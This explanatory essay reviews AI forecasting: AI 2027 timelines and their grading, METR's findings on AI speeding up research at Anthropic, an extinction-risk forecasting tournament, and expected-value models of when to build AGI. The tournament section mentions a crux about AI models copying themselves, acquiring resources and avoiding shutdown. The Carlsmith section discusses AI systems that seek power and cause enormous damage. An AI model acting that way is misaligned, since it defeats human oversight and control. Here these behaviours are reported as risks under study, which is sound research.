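The scenario's timelines model extended METR's line but also allowed for a four-month doubling time, AI tools that speed up research, and doublings that get shorter and shorter. The shrinking doublings can dominate the result. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. An infinite number of them takes only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on today's horizon. Yet over the first three doublings, the shrinking curve gets only about five weeks ahead of the steady one, a difference that is hard to detect in noisy data.

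An AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the idea isn't absurd. But a forecaster who chooses a curve like this has assumed much of the answer. The forecasters have since accepted much of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that people strongly disagree about how much the trend bends, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They added that nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, would be enough to automate coding. One of the curves they had shared in 2025 also contained a plain error. Lifland says he had made his own forecast later than the model's because he expected the model to have unknown faults, and that he is glad he did.

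They responded by building a new model and looking for evidence other than time horizons. This dealt with the mathematics, but some critics had doubts that a better curve would not resolve. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian that an AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society.

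### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own 2025 forecasts. For each number, it estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the story, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. It put the overall pace at roughly 0.65. Most of the story's descriptions of events were on schedule. The results for some of the individual forecasts are below.

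| Forecast | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Taken individually, the fifteen forecasts give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors averaged over categories instead. For time horizons, the result also depends on the comparison curve. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve containing the error.

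A critic at Second Thoughts argued that the 65% made the scenario look more accurate than it was. The figure came mainly from measures such as test scores and data-centre construction, he wrote, while the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. This complaint is serious because the whole scenario depends on that speed-up. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue does at least show that customers find the systems useful. Another reply, on the AI Futures Project's blog, was that the 17% was low partly because AI 2027 had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, so even after real progress during the year, the new estimate was close to the original one.

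The authors convert the pace of progress into dates by dividing the story's timeline by that pace. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, the 21 months become 32 (21 / 0.65), which moves the start to December 2027, and the 33 months become 51, which moves the end to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and their new model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

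The AI Futures Project later raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August 2026 to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the 21 months become 28 and full automation of coding arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028. Some of the improvement came from changes in the grading, since by August the project had dropped out-of-date forecasts, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. These adjusted dates assume that reality will stay behind the scenario by the same proportion, which is an odd assumption because the scenario has AI progress speeding up further progress.

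### Medians that moved both ways

Over 2025 the authors' forecasts got later. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. Their milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

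They gave four reasons. They had switched to METR's updated tasks, added three new models to the data and shortened their estimates of the doubling time (from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's case). Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, though he had no measurement to support either figure. This threefold cut removed about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brought the date forward by about six months.

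In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a central 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. The authors had by then estimated the date in three ways, from time horizons, revenue and the speed-up in coding, and were encouraged that the answers were similar. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admitted they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

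### Forecasters who expected slower progress

Most forecasters outside the group gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100, and the median among superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, was 2047. Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But AI systems had been beating the experts' forecasts on benchmarks, which the institute took as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a first general AI system had moved later, and was October 2032 as of July 2026.

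AI progress can exceed forecasts on some measures and fall short on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews an AI Digest survey that asked people to predict results for the end of 2025. Respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model got 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Moving all their dates earlier would have corrected the revenue forecast but made the benchmark forecast worse.

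### How much AI speeds up AI research

For a long time the best evidence on this was discouraging. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

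The trial covered early tools and unusually experienced people, but it is a good reason to be careful with what programmers have reported since. A later METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put their coding speed-up at 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean.

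The AI Futures Project based its favourite forecasting method on figures like these. The method assumes that the gain from AI (the speed-up minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times in August 2026 and 20 times at the Automated Coder stage, with the gain doubling every five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder stage arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Anthropic's surveys suggest if their bias has stayed constant, it arrives in November 2027.

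Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and the computers to run them on. METR studied the whole research process by spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

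METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence.

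Anthropic at first found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress, but later reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with its Opus 5.5 model and about 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, which suggests that outsiders who study only public models will notice an acceleration late. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

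The doubling remains uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR pointed out that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, how much of the acceleration AI itself has caused.

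The report changed the scenario authors' minds within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 (80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7), which put it five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In February the speed-up of AI research had been one of the forecasts furthest behind schedule. Less than three months before the report, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. They weren't sure why the model had missed it. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

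Others thought they had overreacted. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argued that people who needed METR's report to change their minds should have changed them months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted that Anthropic had reported a substantial speed-up six weeks before, in its documentation for Opus 5.5.

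### Trends, thresholds and effects

Forecasts that extended measured trends did fairly well over a year or two. AI 2027 was close on revenue, most of the growth in computing power and, once its graph was corrected, time horizons. It put China's best models about six months behind America's in mid-2026, and the measured gap was about seven. The trends can still change, as they seem to have done at Anthropic.

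Forecasters have been much worse at predicting when AI will reach particular thresholds. To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, they need to estimate the trend in AI capabilities, the level on that trend at which such a system would appear, and how much AI will speed up the work before then. Kokotajlo revised his views on the trend and the level within a single quarter. METR's report then undermined the forecasters' estimate of the speed-up.

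AI's effects on the world have been even harder to predict. Programmers in METR's trial couldn't tell whether AI had helped them even after they had finished their tasks. AI 2027 forecast that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened, and Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached the level of security it described for OpenBrain. Its largest numerical error by August was in forecasting how much the public would care about AI, although its authors suspect they chose a poor survey to measure this.

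Changing forecasts make it hard to plan precautions that take a long time to prepare. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if 2027 passes uneventfully. A two-and-a-half-year safety project that began in February 2026 would have finished before Kokotajlo's median date at the time, but nine months after the median he gave that August.

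## The forecasting tournament that tried to put a number on extinction

Planners need a date for AGI to know how long they have to prepare, and a probability of disaster to decide how much the preparation is worth. Until 2022, most published probabilities were individual opinions. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, gave a widely quoted estimate of 10% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within about a century. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier research had identified the first superforecasters, looked for a systematic survey of such risks with Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they couldn't find one.

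The institute ran its own survey, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, which produced about five million words.

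Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommended reciprocal scoring for such questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. The idea is that if everyone else is trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answers is to work out the right one. The institute also offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

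### The medians for AI

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians below. "Extinction" meant AI had reduced the human population to under 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant it had killed more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
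| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

AI experts thought human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. But the two groups gave nearly identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from asteroid strikes and other causes outside human control, for which they could start from the historical record.

People who scored well on reciprocal scoring, which measures skill at predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower figures. The median for extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This would be a reason to favour the low figures if the same skill carried over to predicting extinction. However, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and the superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting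 one another. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together a lot, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

The recruits weren't a random sample of experts either. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to an effective altruism meetup. The effective altruism movement has a long-standing interest in extinction. The wording of the question may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought this would have affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had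 tested them.

### Months of argument

The organisers had hoped that argument would bring the two groups together, but according to the institute's announcement, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesian reasoners weighing evidence about the distant future, which is roughly how Muehlhauser wanted people to plan AGI. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views and worry less about embarrassing errors when the answer is decades away. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

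The debate also had faults. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he couldn't get superforecasters who suspected AI was hype to look closely at why he disagreed. Other participants complained of written exchanges with near-strangers in which a reply could take more than a week. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. ChatGPT appeared a month after the tournament ended, but when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most kept their forecasts.

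In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, so their figures don't represent experts in general.

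Among worried participants, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end. Among sceptics, it rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and the institute judged that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader pointed out that the worried group began its own summary with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right", and that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left this out.

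Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on ones that would be settled by 2030. They expected one of the best of these to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. A strong crux for the worried group was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, still a twentieth of the worried group's final figure.

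The groups agreed much more about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics a 30% chance. These forecasts were closer partly because the question counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

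These disagreements arose because the two groups compared AI with different sets of past events. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Hardly anything due by 2030 would show which comparison was right. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That may be sensible, but a group would be slow to change its view if all its members were waiting for each other.

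### Scoring the short-term questions

The tournament also asked about nearer events, partly to learn whether forecasters who were right about them tended to hold a particular view on extinction. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

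Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

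None of this showed who was right about extinction. The correlations between people's scores and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero.

The superforecasters gave a low figure for extinction only partly because they expected slow AI progress, so their poor record on AI is a limited reason to discount that figure. After the tournament, the institute asked people to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is advancing quickly could still be far less worried than the typical expert.

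Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that even waiting until 2100 might not settle the argument. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, called the tournament the best exercise of its kind and used its results to argue that governments should ignore such figures, though they did not object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity. They argued that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that if the justification is a probability, someone has to be able to explain where it came from. They considered three ways to explain such a probability.

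One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car insurance different reasonable choices give similar answers. For extinction through AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these gives any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

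Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on inventions and on how governments behave.

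Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement and ask people to trust it because of earlier successes. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons not to. Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another, and we wouldn't believe a good election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. A track record is also weak evidence of skill at judging small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, this forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and loses very little each time. On a standard scoring rule, their average scores differ by something like 0.0001, while a single score varies by about 0.3 through luck. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably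 which forecaster was better.

As that example shows, a habit of exaggerating small risks can go unnoticed in a record of mostly ordinary events, but it would show up much sooner in a record of rare ones. Suppose someone says "1%" about 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of none happening would have been only about 5% (0.99^300), so 300 well-chosen questions would give good evidence of the habit. But nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction through AI, so the objection still holds for extinction.

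Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why the figures might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions must justify them. Like Goertzel's rule about the burden of proof, this argument doesn't make the risk any smaller.

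### What the replies establish

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament before moving to the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers make those claims clearer. A word like "negligible" also expresses an estimate, but different readers will interpret it very differently. As an example, she noted that while newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. She argued that such changes are informative even when no set of past cases obviously applies, and that forecasters can say in advance which events would change their minds.

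She is right about clarity. The worried and sceptical groups had to write down numbers before they could find out how much of their disagreement was about timing. The Ukraine example is weaker support, because there are many past invasions to compare it with and everyone knew the answer within three months. Her hope that early warning signs will bring people closer to agreement looks optimistic after the adversarial collaboration, whose participants worked hard to find such signs and found none they expected to close much of the gap.

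A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty about the risk of extinction doesn't apply in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase that risk, but if nobody can estimate it, it is hard to see how they know this. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. The essay has no good answer to this. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that nobody can verify a figure of 3% or 0.38%, and the institute's own scoring supports them, but they haven't shown that governments should act as though the true figure were low.

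### Estimates built from steps

Some researchers try to improve on a single guess by dividing the path to disaster into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a report on AI systems that seek power. The table simplifies Hadshar's list of Carlsmith's first four steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand strategy | 65% |
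| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% |

Multiplying these gives about 13.5%. Carlsmith's final figure for an existential catastrophe was 5%, which implies about a 37% chance that enormous damage would lead to permanent disaster.

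Dividing the path this way lets critics see where they disagree. Someone who would change the 40% to 10% but accepts everything else should end up at a little over 1%. But the choice of steps also affects the answer. A person who is unsure about everything and writes 50% each time gets 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six. The same method can be used to estimate the chance of survival. If survival depends on six things going right, as the worried forecasters might put it, and each has a 90% chance, then humanity has a 53% chance of surviving and the risk is 47%. Both calculations are valid, but the first assumes that extinction needs a long chain of events and survival happens by default, while the second assumes the reverse.

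### Means and medians

Carlsmith's figures are best guesses, and someone might well be unsure whether a step deserves 20% or 80%. When the probabilities of several steps are multiplied together, this uncertainty can push the mean risk well above the median. Suppose a disaster needs four steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the others. The 16 possible combinations are equally likely, and the risk ranges from 0.16%, when all four steps are at 20%, to 41%, when all four are at 80%. The median is 2.56%, with two steps at each value, but the mean is 6.25%. The table shows what happens as the uncertainty grows.

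| Probability of each step | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 20% or 80% | 2.56% | 6.25% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.81% | 6.25% |

Greater uncertainty about the steps lowers the median risk but doesn't change the mean. Bates's essay "Dissolving AI Risk" applied this kind of reasoning to Carlsmith's steps. A person can therefore truthfully say both that the risk is probably below 3% and that the chance of disaster is above 6%.

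A decision based on expected value needs the mean. In the 20%-or-80% case, if 10,000 planets faced this situation, disaster would strike about 625 of them, but a planner who used the median would prepare for 256. The five worst of the 16 combinations account for 82% of the total risk, and the median doesn't reflect how bad they are. If the four steps are instead either all at 20% or all at 80%, the mean rises from 6.25% to about 21%.

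The tournament's medians raise a related problem, because they summarise disagreement between people. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it between 3% and 12%. Their mean was therefore at least about 3.8%, even if everyone else answered close to 0%. The institute had a good reason to prefer medians, since one person answering 90% would have added about three percentage points to the mean of a group of 29. Whether a planner should use the mean depends on whether the experts are equally likely to be right, which we can't tell from the scores so far.

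### Starting from the decision

Hickman thought that the details of these distributions mattered less than the level of risk a policymaker would find unacceptable. This suggests that planners could first calculate the probability at which their decision would change, then ask only whether the true figure is above or below it.

On the invented scale from the Singularity Institute dispute (100 for safe AGI, −1,000 for extinction), building AGI is worthwhile only if the probability of extinction is below about 9%. If AGI arrives by 2070, the tournament's superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1% and its AI experts at 6%, so both groups would build it. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration, at 20%, would not. The same scale can be used to judge a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk but lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5 points. Extinction is 1,100 points worse than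 safe AGI, so the reduction in risk is worth 110 times the probability of extinction, and the precaution is worth taking if that probability is above about 0.45%. Superforecasters and experts would both take it, though the sceptics, at 0.12%, would not. The sixfold disagreement between superforecasters and experts matters only for decisions with a threshold between 1% and 6%.

The tournament provided some evidence of this sort of agreement. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

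Even with a threshold, someone has to judge how bad extinction would be and how much a precaution would reduce the risk, because we can't infer either from the probability of catastrophe. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor observed that with an asteroid we can at least say what would happen if nobody acted. AI has no such baseline, because companies have to make their systems fairly controllable to sell them. People also disagree about whether restricting AI development would reduce the danger or increase it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it would increase the danger, a high probability of extinction would be a reason not to restrict development.

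## Expected-value models of whether and when to build AGI

On the invented scale from the Singularity Institute dispute, building AGI was worthwhile only if the chance of extinction was below about 9%. Economists and philosophers have tried to replace such scores with quantities people can estimate, like incomes and years of life. Their thresholds for acceptable extinction risk range from under 1% to almost 100%, because the thresholds depend heavily on what would make AGI worth having and whose interests count.

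### The break-even rule

Suppose a single decision-maker must either build AGI now or never build it. Let B be the gain if it goes well and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, taking never building it as zero. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of building is (1 − p)B − pL, which equals B − p(B + L). This is positive only if

p < B / (B + L).

With B at 100 and L at 1,000, the threshold is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. It is 50% if the loss equals the gain and 1% if the loss is 99 times as large. By the same rule, someone who would accept a 1% risk but refuse a 2% risk must think the loss is between 49 and 99 times as large as the gain.

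### Wealth and survival in Jones's model

Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth in consumption per person to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it.

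To compare the two, Jones valued a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption. A year of AI adds 10% to consumption, so using it is worthwhile. But as people get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their consumption. Once the multiple reaches ten, the risk from another year of AI cancels out the gain, and society should stop.

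How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The multiple then rises so slowly that society should use AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American is at 6 today and could never get above 7, even with infinite wealth. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

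If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the loss from a year of AI is 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%, so society should never start, whatever the value of γ. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

His second model calculates the largest one-off risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

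| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% comes from comparing average well-being with and without AI. Infinite consumption would put everyone at the ceiling of 7. Without AI, ordinary growth would bring people closer to that ceiling, and their average well-being, after discounting the future, would be 6.5. The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − p) × 7 is greater than 6.5, so p must be below 7.1%.

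Longer lives make much more difference than infinite wealth because the limit on the value of wealth doesn't apply to extra years of life. To an individual, avoiding death through a cancer cure is worth as much as avoiding death by not building AI.

Jones also tried giving more weight to the future. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the threshold fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI didn't lengthen lives, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI did lengthen lives, the threshold rose from 30% to 91%, partly because Jones kept the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster. He also gives a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year and the future counts as much as the present. Doubling lifespans then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50%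 risk of extinction to double lifespans.

Jones points out that his planner treats 10% of people dying for certain and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Many people think the second is worse, and would take the planner's equal treatment of the two as a reason to doubt the way it adds up outcomes.

Jones left out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), an extension for readers in the effective altruism movement. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. After he corrected it, pausing was the best choice in the model in some cases where it had not been before.

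### Bostrom's years of life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared outcomes in years of life, counting only people alive now. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average. Successful superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 more years on average. Since success would add 1,360 years and extinction would remove 40, launching immediately raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

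The first threshold is so high because, in Bostrom's view, people now alive have little to lose. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom worked out how long humanity should wait for safer AI. In this model, people die at a constant rate until the launch, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the falling risk saves more years of life than the deaths during the wait cost. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

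p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (about 0.07%), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk is already below p*, the best choice is to launch immediately. The waits below are Bostrom's, and the target risks follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
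|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Slow progress on safety is a reason to launch sooner and accept a much higher risk, because people die during the wait while safety improves very little. Very fast progress also makes the wait fairly short, because the safety work is soon finished.

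These results depend on the assumptions. If people discount future years by 3% a year, a planner who starts at 50% risk and reduces it by 1% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again.

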